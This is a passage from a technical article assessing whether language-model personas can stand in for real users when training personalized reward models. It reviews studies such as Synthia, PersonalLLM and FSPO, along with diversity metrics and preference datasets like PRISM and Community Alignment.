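| Consistency across related questions, second survey | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Synthia matched or beat Anthology using a model less than half the size. But both are about five times as far from the real answers as the human reference, and the gap between them is small by comparison. The consistency rows use Cronbach's alpha, which is high when a person's answers to related questions are consistent with each other. The personas reach only about half the human value. The simulated philosophers had the opposite fault, since their answers were too consistent. Both faults are bad for a user-conditioned model.

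*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) distinguishes between matching a specific person's answers (individual fidelity), the distribution of answers across a group, and the relationships among answers. DeepPersona's test covers the group distribution, and Synthia's covers both the distribution and the relationships. Neither tests individual fidelity, which is the closest of the three to label fidelity in preference data.

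### Does more detail make a persona more accurate?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of attributes and found that scores rose up to 200–250 attributes and dropped at 300. A language model gave these scores to advice tailored to the persona, such as a holiday plan. More attributes give the adviser more to mention, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the persona answers as a real person would. The survey comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail either, because DeepPersona and OpenCharacter also differ in how the text is made. Their difference in detail was modest, with GPT-4o counting 51 attributes in DeepPersona and 39 in OpenCharacter.

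Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, ran a cleaner test that points the other way. They began with 1,000 personas per US state, holding only age, sex, race and state from census data. Then they had language models add detail in three steps:

- measurable facts such as income and occupation, in the Census Bureau's own categories,
- subjective ones such as political affiliation and leisure interests,
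- a free-form life description.

Each version voted in simulated presidential elections. The bare census personas came closest to the real results, and each added layer of detail tended to push the vote further left. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the Democrats won every state in 2024 when the personas had the most detail. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, elections that were presumably in the models' training data, and it persisted when one model wrote the personas and another played them.

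The drift also appeared outside politics. More detailed personas favored a greener, more expensive car over a cheaper one, liberal arts degrees over science ones, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare with on these questions, so their results show a shift but can't establish that it was an error. The shift is still worrying for preference data, since a reward model trained on the labels would learn it as a human preference.

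*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues instead that more detailed and realistic profiles simulate personality better, even though its personas were also made by having a language model add detail to basic census profiles. The disagreement may be partly due to the outcome, since predicting answers to a personality questionnaire is different from predicting votes.

It is more useful to distinguish personas by where their details come from. Suppose a model writes Rosa's hobbies and politics from her age, job and town. Those details add no information about real school bus drivers beyond what the model already learned, and if what it learned is skewed, the persona now states the skew as a fact about her. The same model then relies on that fact when it plays Rosa. Details from Rosa's own posts could correct the skew instead. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026)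 similarly concludes that personas help mainly by carrying evidence about real behaviour, and only when they represent the population in question.

Synthia gives some support to this. When a persona drew on fewer than 20 posts, the posts backed up 58% of the claims in its life story. With 100–200 posts the figure was 75%, and beyond 200 it stopped rising. About 63% of the invented Anthology stories contained at least one contradiction, compared with 18% for Synthia and 4% for short personas written by people. (The paper's text prints the first two as 0.63% and 0.18%, which can't be right if the average Anthology story has almost one contradiction.) The language model that judged contradictions agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time, so the gap is more reliable than the exact numbers. Fewer contradictions also don't guarantee better answers. On the second Pew survey, the short personas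 written by people were furthest from the real answer distribution, although they did comparatively well on consistency across related questions.

Each of these comparisons keeps the number of personas roughly fixed, so they don't show how to trade off more detail per persona against more personas. They do suggest prioritizing details from real records, which seem to help a little, over details made up by a language model, which are easy to add but may do harm.

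### Measuring spread in choices

Many measures of persona diversity score the descriptions. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how unusual each persona was on a five-point scale, and DeepPersona scored 4.1 against 2.9 for OpenCharacter. But a reward model is trained on the personas' choices, without the biographies, so the variation that matters is in the choices.

The approach that takes the fewest resources uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A developer asks each persona to answer the same prompts, embeds the answers, and averages the similarity between personas. High similarity suggests low spread, but low similarity is harder to interpret because two answers can differ in wording while reflecting the same values. For example, Doan and colleagues rewrote users' messages with new spelling, punctuation and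 slang while keeping the request the same, and a judge found the intent intact in 96.6% of conversations.

Embedding measures also depend on which model wrote the text. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* had two language models write example responses for the same six concepts, such as fluency and creativity, from identical prompts. Each model's examples gave a direction in embedding space for each concept. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions, where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, so those directions were nearly unrelated and, if anything, slightly opposed.

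It is safer to show all the personas the same pairs of responses and record their picks. Here is an invented example with ten prompts, where A is the longer response and B the shorter.

| Persona | Biography | Picks on prompts 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 61, drives a school bus in a small town | B B B B A B B B B A |
| Amina | 38, owns a bakery in Detroit | B B B B A B B B B A |
| Piotr | 70, retired church organist in Chicago | B B B B A B B A B A |
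| Lucy | 29, tax lawyer in Boston | B B B B A B B B B B |
| Daniel | 24, studies physiotherapy | A A A A A B A A B A |

For personas $i$ and $j$ and $M$ prompts, the disagreement rate is the share of prompts on which their picks $c_i$ and $c_j$ differ:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[c_i(m) \neq c_j(m)\right]$$

| | Rosa | Amina | Piotr | Lucy | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
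| Rosa | – | 0% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Amina | 0% | – | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Piotr | 10% | 10% | – | 20% | 50% |
| Lucy | 10% | 10% | 20% | – | 70% |
| Daniel | 60% | 60% | 50% | 70% | – |

Average disagreement across all ten pairs of personas is 30%, but it falls to 10% without Daniel. Rosa, Amina, Piotr and Lucy have descriptions with nothing in common, yet they choose almost identically. In a pooled model they count as four votes for the same taste. Adding Amina, Piotr and Lucy to a pool of Rosa and Daniel therefore moves it from an even split to about 80/20 and adds hardly any coverage of other tastes.

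Two other measurements help interpret a matrix like this. The first is how often the language model changes its picks when it plays the same persona twice. If it changed one pick in ten for Rosa, the differences among Rosa, Amina, Piotr and Lucy would be no larger than noise. The second is how often real people disagree on the same prompts. All five personas agree on prompts 5 and 6, and a set of such prompts would show little disagreement among any users, real or synthetic.

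Castricato and colleagues used a related measure to find out which parts of a persona description affect its choices. For each attribute, they built 40 personas from three other attributes, then compared the personas' choices on 20 questions with and without the attribute added. Lower agreement means the attribute changes more choices. No single attribute dominated. A developer could use the same test to cut biographical details that don't affect choices.

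### Counting independent directions

A disagreement matrix becomes unwieldy with a thousand personas, and an average hides clusters. A summary that copes with both is the effective rank, which estimates how many independent patterns of preference the picks contain. Write A as +1 and B as −1, so that the picks form a grid with a row per persona and a column per prompt. A standard decomposition (the singular value decomposition) splits the grid into independent patterns and gives each a strength $s_k$. With $p_k = s_k / \sum_j s_j$ as each pattern's share of the total strength,

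$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

The result is 1 if one pattern explains everything and 5 if five patterns are equally strong. The five personas above score 3.4, which seems high for one cluster plus Daniel. The cause is two stray picks, Piotr's on prompt 8 and Lucy's on prompt 10. If those two had matched Rosa's, the score would be 1.9. With so few prompts, two picks out of fifty can make a pool look almost twice as varied, so the self-disagreement check is needed here too.

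*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* applied the same formula to directions in embedding space. Its library of eleven named concepts, including helpfulness, factuality, safety and creativity, had an effective rank of only 3.48. The directions for safety and values had a similarity of 0.98, so two personas defined by those concepts would be nearly the same user.

### How much spread persona prompts produce

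In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) measured the spread of a large pool of personas. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong language models answer each one, so that most answers were good and the choice between them depended on taste. They then compared two simulated populations of 1,000 users on 1,000 test prompts. In one, each user was a random persona from PersonaHub, and a single reward model scored the eight answers with that persona in its prompt. In the other, each user was a random weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, with no biography.

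| Share of prompts on which | PersonaHub personas | Mixtures of ten reward models |
|---|---|---|
| one answer wins a majority of users | about 90% | about 50% |
| at least five of the eight answers are somebody's favourite | about 30% | about 60% |

On this basis, Zollo and colleagues describe the preferences from persona prompts as half as diverse. With a thousand biographies, the winner was the same nine times out of ten, which fits the idea that a model keeps some of the same preferences whichever persona it plays.

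The comparison has limits, though. The researchers don't claim that the mixtures depict people accurately. The mixtures' diversity also depends on a setting that controls how evenly each user's weights spread over the ten reward models, and more even weights give more uniform preferences. So "half as diverse" means half as diverse as a population whose diversity the researchers chose. The persona side used one reward model, which may be less sensitive to a biography than a chat model that has learned to play roles. The second measure is also fragile, since one eccentric user in a thousand is enough to make an answer somebody's favourite. The majority measure doesn't have this weakness and shows a gap of similar size.

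The result shows that variety can come from the scoring models as well as from the persona descriptions. This is another reason to divide personas among several models, though models may not disagree in the same ways people do.

### Synthetic users with a known separation

Measures of spread show that personas differ, but not whether a reward model could learn the differences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* includes a control experiment for this, using the 60 synthetic users whose preferences conflict by design. The researchers knew each user's preferences exactly, because they built them as follows:

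1. Have a language model write pairs of responses that differ in one concept, and use the average difference between their embeddings as that concept's direction. Keep ten concepts that are fairly independent.
2. Give each user a few concepts to like and a few to dislike. Reject any candidate whose overall preference direction is too close to that of an existing user.
3. For each of 60 prompts, have the model write 20 responses, one high and one low on each concept. All users judge this same pool of 1,200 responses.
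4. Score every response with the user's own formula and record which of two wins, skipping pairs where the scores are close.

No language model played these users, so their labels contain no role-playing errors. This makes the control a best case for persona data.

In the second step, the researchers had to measure closeness on the directions that produced the labels. When they used a version that ignored differences in scale between concepts, they missed pairs of users with a similarity of about 0.95. The shared pool in the third step matters because, if each user judged only responses written for them, a single score could get every label right by detecting which response was tailored. PERSONA's pairs are built this way, with a generic answer set against a rewrite for the persona, and the rewrite is assumed to win. A reward model could do well on such data by learning what a GPT-4 rewrite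 looks like.

The separation worked as intended. Users had opposite preferences on 37% of the distinct response pairs. A user's own fitted direction predicted their held-out choices about 40 percentage points better than another randomly chosen user's did. On the real data, the difference was about zero.

Even so, the 60 users were less varied than their number suggests. A model with a single shared direction, which each user could weight positively or negatively, predicted 89% of held-out choices, and accuracy stopped improving at four directions. The researchers also tested, at several levels of separation, whether each user's fitted direction was closer to that user's true direction than to anyone else's. This was true for only about half of the users. A model can therefore predict synthetic users' choices accurately while confusing many of them with one another, so high held-out accuracy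 does not prove that a pool contains as many kinds of user as it has personas.

The researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data that split users into two groups with opposite wants. At moderate strength, 15 choices per user were enough to place 99% of users in the correct group. When the planted preference was made eight times stronger, accuracy stayed at about 83%. So beyond some point, making personas more different doesn't make their differences easier to learn.

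## A pipeline trained on synthetic users and tried on real people

Measures of spread and planted preferences only compare a persona pool with itself. Singh and colleagues trained a language model on the choices of 1,500 personas, then had real people compare its answers with those of other models. This is probably the closest thing to a direct test of whether varied synthetic users prepare a model for real ones. They concluded that high diversity was "crucial" to the transfer, along with consistent preferences within each user. Their experiment suggests that training on synthetic preferences can produce answers real people like, but it can't establish that diversity was the reason.

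Their method, few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), trains an assistant directly, as DPO does, and puts a few of the user's past choices in its prompt. They tried it on three tasks. In Reviews, the model writes about films and books in a style the user likes. In Explain Like I'm X, it matches explanations to the user's level of education. In Roleplay, it answers everyday questions, such as what to do in San Francisco this weekend or which podcast to try. Real people judged only the Roleplay answers.

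### Personas and questions

The researchers had a language model write 30 short seed personas for every combination of age, place and gender, 1,500 in total. One is a 22-year-old woman from Asia who goes to local festivals in traditional dress and shares stories of her family's heritage. GPT-4o then wrote the questions.

The figure of 1,500 personas is uncertain. *Persona-Pruner* (2026), a role-playing study that reused the data, reports 420 persona descriptions. That may be only part of the pool, because Singh and colleagues supplied a subset of the data with their paper. However, the full Roleplay data has about 420,000 examples, which is 1,000 per persona if there are 420 personas and 280 if there are 1,500. The round number seems more likely to have been chosen deliberately. The results below don't depend on which count is right, because the researchers never varied the number of personas.

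### Answers from several viewpoints

Personas can disagree only if the answers on offer differ in ways they care about. For the other two tasks, the researchers got varied answers by asking a model to answer as a randomly chosen persona, which they call persona steering. In Roleplay the persona descriptions were too thin for this, and the answers came out similar. So they used viewpoint conditioning:

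1. Ask a model to list different viewpoints from which someone could answer the question.
2. For each viewpoint, separately ask for an answer that sticks to it.

For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be to watch YouTube videos, use a recipe book or take a class. The researchers guessed that younger, more technical people would like the videos and that the class would suit people with time and money to spare. They also collected answers from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o models, most of them larger than the model they were training.

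To measure the effect, they embedded ten answers to each of 100 questions and averaged the similarity between answers to the same question, where 1 would mean identical.

| How the answers were produced | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One small model, low randomness | 0.96 |
| The same model, high randomness | 0.94 |
| The same model with persona steering | 0.81 |
| The same model with viewpoint conditioning | 0.78 |
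| Several models with viewpoint conditioning | 0.71 |

Increasing the randomness had almost no effect on similarity. Switching from personas to viewpoints lowered it by 0.03, and using several models lowered it by a further 0.07. This fits the earlier evidence that adding a second model increases variety more than giving the same model a new prompt.

These numbers describe the answers, not how much the personas differ. Personas need varied answers in order to choose differently, but a thousand personas could look at ten very different answers and nearly all pick the same one, which is roughly what Zollo and colleagues found with PersonaHub personas.

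### Refining the personas

Labels for a persona with a thin description tend to contradict each other. Singh and colleagues give the example of a persona whose description doesn't mention diet. The labelling model might choose vegan cake recipes for this persona in one pair and steakhouses for date night in another. A model trained on such labels can't learn stable preferences for the persona.

They fixed this by refining each persona one pair at a time:

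1. Show a model such as GPT-4o the description, a question and two answers.
2. If the description settles which answer the persona would prefer, label the pair.
3. If it doesn't, have the model pick an answer at random and add a line to the description that would lead a later judge to the same choice.
4. Carry the longer description forward to the next pair.
5. At the end, relabel all of the persona's pairs using the finished description.

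For the 22-year-old festival-goer, for instance, the question was about starting a career in digital marketing. One answer suggested hands-on freelance work for small businesses and non-profits, and the other building a personal website. Her description then gained a line about preferring hands-on experience and connecting with local communities.

To check whether refinement worked, the researchers had GPT-4o label each pair ten times and measured the entropy of its picks. Entropy, measured here with natural logarithms, is 0 if the picks never change and 0.69 if they split evenly. Refinement lowered it from 0.64 to 0.13. If every pair had the same split between the two answers, this would be a change from 66/34 to about 97/3.

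This is a large gain in consistency, but it measures how well GPT-4o agrees with itself. It doesn't measure label fidelity, because no real person's choices were involved. Part of the gain may also come from the refinement method, which writes the answers to particular questions into the description. If the check reused some of those questions, GPT-4o only had to read the answers from the description.

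### Do refined personas escape stereotypes?

Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks make a language model less likely to invent only people who match its own stereotypes. Each of the $N$ pairs could go either way, so a finished description could correspond to any of $2^N$ sets of preferences, including ones the model would never have associated with that age or country. They also argue that asking for several viewpoints on each question produces less stereotyped answers to choose from.

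The reply is partly convincing. Picking at random breaks the link between a persona's demographics and its tastes, at least when the description leaves the matter open. But when the model treats the description as sufficient, it relies on its own assumptions about what such a person would like. A model also proposed the viewpoints, so an answer that no model generates never reaches any persona.

Random picks are also a problem because real people's tastes go together in patterns, and a user-conditioned model has to learn these patterns to predict one choice from another. If coin flips decide many of a persona's preferences, the patterns that remain come from whatever the labelling model infers from the added lines. For instance, a line about hands-on experience might lead it to prefer cooking classes to recipe books.

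Of the five finished personas the paper prints, three are interested in sustainability or the environment: a Swiss financial analyst, a journalist from Asia and a young activist from Africa. A fourth, a painter from Asia, enjoys connecting with nature and prioritises ethical choices. Five examples are too few to prove much, but they fit the pattern Li and colleagues found, in which personas chose the greener car more often as a language model added detail to them.

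### Labels and a limit on disagreement

Language models that compare two answers often favour whichever comes first. To remove this bias, Singh and colleagues showed the labelling model every pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the model's pick changed. They also told it to ignore how short many of the responses were.

This filter removes weak preferences as well as bias, because a persona with only a slight preference is most easily swayed by order. The training data therefore contains mostly clear preferences, while real people also have many weak ones.

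As a last step, they regenerated the data if personas disagreed too often, since meta-learning needs some overlap between users. The only disagreement figures in the paper are for a sample of five personas, some of whom disagree a lot and some very little.

The pipeline increased the variety of answers but capped persona spread because the researchers considered too much disagreement harmful. The "diversity" they credit is mainly variety in questions and answers.

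### Training on a few choices at a time

Each training example starts with several of one persona's choices, followed by a new question. Call this whole prompt $x$, the answer the persona chose $y_w$, and the one it rejected $y_l$. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started from. For any answer $y$, the log ratio

$$g(y) = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

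is positive if training has made that answer more likely. The difference $h = g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ measures how much training has favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. Training minimises

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This is the loss from identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. DPO always rewards a larger $h$, though by less and less, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed value of $h$, which is 100 with the recommended $\beta = 0.005$.

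As in DPO, the log ratios also serve as rewards, so the tuned assistant doubles as a user-conditioned reward model.

The researchers tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They trained it for one pass through the data to imitate the chosen answers and for another with the IPO loss.

In an extended version, called user description rationalization, the model first writes a description of the user from their choices, then answers using that description. It is rewarded for descriptions that come close to the persona's real one. One persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures. From her choices, the model described a thoughtful nature-lover who values human connection over technology and possessions. That may be right about her temperament, but it leaves out the travel blog. Asked about volunteering, the model suggested community gardens, conservation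 work and animal shelters.

### Results on synthetic users

GPT-4o judged the Roleplay answers. It read the description of a persona held out of training, then picked the better of two answers to a held-out question, one from the method under test and one from the untuned model. The paper refers in one place to "1500 real users", but these are personas.

| Method | What it knows about the user | Win rate over the untuned model |
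|---|---|---|
| Pooled IPO | nothing | 72.4% |
| Untuned model, with choices in the prompt | past choices | 63.2% |
| Supervised tuning on chosen answers | past choices | 62.8% |
| Variational preference learning, an earlier personalised method | past choices | 67.3% |
| FSPO | past choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written user description | past choices | 90.3% |
| Untuned model given the true persona | full description | 90.9% |

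Pooled IPO, which treats every user alike, beat the untuned model 72.4% of the time, or 22.4 points above an even split. FSPO was 32.6 points above an even split. The difference of about ten points is the best estimate of what personalisation added, though the two methods weren't compared head to head. Three methods given the user's choices did worse than pooled IPO, so putting choices in the prompt isn't enough by itself.

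The absolute numbers deserve less weight because the judging procedure is essentially the one that labelled the training data. A high score therefore means that the model learned the labeller's idea of each persona. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that benchmarks built on synthetic personas and model judges may overestimate what systems can do for real people.

The researchers also dropped test comparisons in which the judge's pick depended on the order of the two options. If, hypothetically, this removed a fifth of the comparisons and those would have split evenly, the win rate over all comparisons would be about 76% instead of 82.6%.

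### More data per persona, but not more personas

Two ablations, each reducing one ingredient, look at first like evidence on persona count. Both use Roleplay and held-out synthetic users.

| Share of each persona's data used | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 70.1% | 69.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |

| Past choices in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 65.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 82.6% |

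Singh and colleagues describe both trends as monotonic, but in the data ablation, going from 10% to 25% lowered the score by 0.6 points, which may well be noise.

The data ablation keeps the same personas and changes how many pairs each one labels, so it gives only indirect evidence about persona count. In the regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues, extra data per task helped on new tasks only when there were enough distinct tasks. In the ablation, extra data per persona helped on new personas, as one would expect if the pool already had enough variety for that purpose. But the new personas were generated with the same recipe as the old ones.

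FSPO outperformed the pooled model only when it had eight past choices. With four, it scored 72.1%, no better than the pooled model, which requires none.

The Reviews task is a small test of generalization to new kinds of user. Training used four synthetic users, who wanted reviews to be positive, negative, concise or verbose, and testing used users who combined two of these tastes, such as concise and negative. With eight past choices, FSPO's win rate fell from 80.4% on the original users to 73.6% on the combined ones. Adding the written description raised these rates to 92.3% and 84.6%. So four well-chosen users were enough for the model to handle combinations it had never seen, which fits Kang's result that the directions of preference matter more than the number of people. On the combined users, though, FSPO without the description beat supervised tuning (70.7%) by only about three points.

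FSPO scored 97.8% on the easy version of the Explain Like I'm X task, which has five users, and 91.8% on the hard version, which has 550. The drop can't be attributed to user count, because the questions and kinds of user also changed. The untuned model with choices in its prompt dropped more, from 92.4% to 81.4%.

### The study with real people

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They split participants evenly by gender and continent, to match the traits behind the personas. They also used each participant's age group, continent and gender to choose the questions.

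On the first page, participants chose the answer they preferred from two options for each of nine questions. These picks went into the model's prompt. On the second page, they chose between an FSPO answer and one from a comparison model, shown in random order, for each of eleven new questions. The instructions said the study was about personalization and asked people to follow their individual preferences and choose the more helpful answer. The app was fast because the researchers had generated answers in advance for every possible set of first-page picks.

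They made the competing answers alike in three respects:

- **Length.** They told the untuned model to write about 250 words, which was FSPO's average.
- **Format.** All answers were in plain paragraphs, without headings or bullet points.
- **Number of viewpoints.** Both answers covered the same number, because many people seemed to prefer a direct answer and might like only one of several suggestions.

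FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the untuned model and 72.3% of those with a supervised model trained on the varied answers in the same dataset. An earlier version of the paper, with 25 participants, reported 71.2% and 72.3%. The researchers put the odds of a model no better than the baseline doing this well at less than one in a hundred million. Their test treats every pick as independent, but each person made eleven, so the true odds are less extreme. Even so, participants probably preferred FSPO's answers.

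It is hard to explain why participants liked FSPO's answers, because the human study had no pooled preference-tuned model. Preference tuning may have made the answers better in general. On synthetic users, pooled IPO beat the untuned model 72.4% of the time without any information about the user, so it could plausibly have matched FSPO's 68.2% with real people. The supervised model is an imperfect substitute because it learned only to imitate good answers, not to prefer them to worse ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) covers a later human experiment that includes both a personalised and a pooled preference-tuned model.

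A simpler control could have settled much of this. The researchers already had answers for every possible set of picks, so they could have shown some participants the answers meant for someone with different picks. If people had liked those answers just as much, the personalisation would have had no effect.

The system also used the participants' nine choices, so it did not rely on synthetic data alone. FSPO learned from personas how to use a handful of choices, which real people then supplied. A new user who hasn't made any choices would get less from it.

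### Was diversity crucial?

The researchers showed participants answers from only one FSPO model, so we can't tell whether diversity mattered for real people. That would have required at least two models that differed only in the diversity of their training data. For example, they could have compared this model, trained on 1,500 personas, with one trained on 150, or on 1,500 who all liked similar things. They also didn't try versions without viewpoint conditioning or persona refinement, so the similarity and entropy figures describe the data but don't measure how much either step helped the trained model.

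The argument for diversity therefore comes from domain randomization and meta-learning theory. The human result is consistent with that argument, but it is equally consistent with the possibility that a pool of 50 personas would have worked just as well. On their project page, Singh and colleagues go further, saying that synthetic data transfers "best" when it is both broad and structured. Establishing that would take a comparison with narrower data.

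Researchers can change the synthetic users in a training pipeline and test the effect on real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained assistants that differed only in the simulated user they trained with, then had 283 people judge them. The assistant trained with a role-playing language model beat the untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, and the one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages beat it in 58.1%.

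### The PRISM result

Singh and colleagues also report a more impressive result from running FSPO on PRISM, which contains real people's data. They used the tuned model as a reward model and counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the preferred response the higher likelihood. It got 82.8% of held-out choices right, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO.

The method learned from PRISM's real preferences, with no personas involved, so this result doesn't show that synthetic training transfers to real users. It supports treating each user as a task and putting their choices in the prompt. The size of the gain is surprising, given that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* found that fitting a personal part made predictions slightly worse for new PRISM users.

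### How far the human result reaches

Singh and colleagues call their human study preliminary and ask for further ablations with human judges. They list their control over the questions, the formatting and the number of viewpoints as limitations. Making answers equal in length and format was sensible, since a model can win comparisons just by writing more. But it also kept the study from reflecting some of the most obvious differences in what people want, such as Rosa's preference for three sentences and Daniel's for a table.

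Most of the questions were requests for recommendations about travel, hobbies or films. The researchers deliberately left out questions about values, partly because an assistant that adapts to a user's politics could create an echo chamber, while adapting to someone's taste in holidays is fairly harmless. They also thought many of PRISM's prompts were unlike what people normally ask an assistant, citing one about the moon landing being faked. The study therefore doesn't test whether personas would prepare a model for disagreements over politics or religion.

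The model, Llama 3.2 3B, also has only 3 billion parameters, so it may have had more to gain from tuning than a stronger model that can already infer someone's tastes from a few examples. The researchers leave open how FSPO would work with more capable models.

The paper suggests that companies launching a product with no user history start with synthetic preferences and fine-tune the model on real ones as they arrive, but it doesn't test this approach.

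## Testing on real people's feedback

To test whether a reward model trained on personas works for real users, a developer has to compare its scores with choices that real people made. Recruiting people for every test is slow and expensive, but most tests can use the large collections of such choices that researchers have published. These collections differ in who took part and what they chose between. A careless split of the data can also make a poor reward model look good.

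### Who gave the feedback

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant held about six conversations with language models, two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 models, with each rating linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

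PRISM's sample is broad for this field, but about 65% of it is White, everyone speaks English, and only 60 participants were born in Asia and 50 in the Middle East. The answers come from 2023 models instructed to stay under 50 words, so PRISM is of little use for studying preferences like Rosa's for three sentences or Daniel's for a table.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people. For the dataset, participants picked the best of four answers, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each PRISM prompt has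 one judge. The dataset includes no one from outside the five countries and few people with little schooling.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built PersonalRewardBench, introduced in *SynthesizeMe!*, by filtering two older datasets, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. They kept only users with at least five preference pairs, which excludes occasional visitors. They then used a language model to drop questions with no scope for personal taste, and kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed substantially. This left 723 users from PRISM and 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383. The last filter also removes pairs on which the judges agreed with each other but were wrong about the user, which are the cases a developer of synthetic users would most like to find.

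The similarly named *Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 pairs of responses, but users did not choose between them. Each pair starts from one user's question and a list of what that user needed from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the preferred response to meet the list and the rejected one to avoid it. Five annotators confirmed that the responses differed mainly in meeting the user's needs, with average scores of about 4.9 out of 5 for the preferred responses and 1.5 for the rejected ones. The rejected responses were also slightly less helpful, at 4.3–4.6 compared with 4.9–5.0, so a reward model can get some pairs right by choosing the more helpful response, without using any information about the user.

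| | People | Data | Missing or scarce | Typical best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 68,371 ratings | non-English speakers, Asia, Middle East | 63–65% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | all but five countries, people with little schooling | 69–72% (English part) |
| PersonalRewardBench | 854 | 18,043 pairs | occasional users | 72% (Chatbot Arena), 64% (PRISM) |
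| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 | 2,830 model-written pairs | users' own choices | 72–76% |

These accuracies look low compared with the roughly 90% typical of synthetic benchmarks. They also provide little evidence so far that personalisation helps. On PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues found that an ordinary pooled reward model reached 71.5% on the Chatbot Arena users and 64.3% on the PRISM users, while three earlier personalised methods scored between 54% and 61%. The comparison somewhat favours the pooled model because it was trained on the unfiltered data.

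*Personalized RewardBench* argues that its benchmark predicts how well a reward model will work for training or steering an assistant. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and results was 0.26 when reward models picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when they were used to train an assistant. Both correlations are higher than PersonalRewardBench's, but with only six reward models, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance. The judge also scored the assistants using the same lists of needs that defined the benchmark.

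### Answers that are too alike

A test can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If every answer is secular, the data won't show this difference, however varied the people are.

To check how common this is, the researchers asked nationally representative samples in the five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, and asked 21 language models the same questions. People's choices varied widely, but the models' answers in English clustered around secular values and individual self-expression, a region that covered only 41% of the people. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that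 expressed traditional values.

To fix this, they asked one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then fine-tuned models on PRISM's prompts with different sets of answers, using GPT-4o to choose the answer that best fitted a given value. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved towards the value. Models trained on answers from the single model given the new instruction beat the untuned model in around 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results, but it did so for all the sets, so the difference must come from the answers.

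Singh and colleagues found that adding models made answers more varied in wording, but the instruction evidently matters more than the number of models for variety in values. A null result on PRISM is therefore ambiguous, because a reward model might have learned a real difference from its personas that doesn't show up when the answers express similar values. Community Alignment is the better test because its answers come from the diverse-values method. Personal scoring functions didn't help on either dataset, which suggests that similar answers aren't the whole explanation.

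### What a random split gives away

A reward model's test score measures how well it will do with new people only if the test users' choices are kept out of training. Randomly setting aside a fifth of PRISM's preference pairs doesn't ensure this. Four answers to one opening prompt make six pairs, so if the training data shows that someone preferred A to B and B to C, the answer to the test pair of A against C follows from the training data. Even when the prompts differ, the model has trained on the same person's other choices. PersonalRewardBench rightly splits its data by user, with 40% of users for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. But Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled model on everything outside the test users' target pairs, which by that description includes other choices by the same people.

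Keeping every person entirely on one side of the split solves this problem, but others remain. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a small reward model 25 times on each of PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, leaving out a different fifth of the users each time. Every pair was therefore in the training data for 20 of the models and absent for five. For each pair they calculated

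$$\text{memorization} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

and looked for features of the pair that predicted the result.

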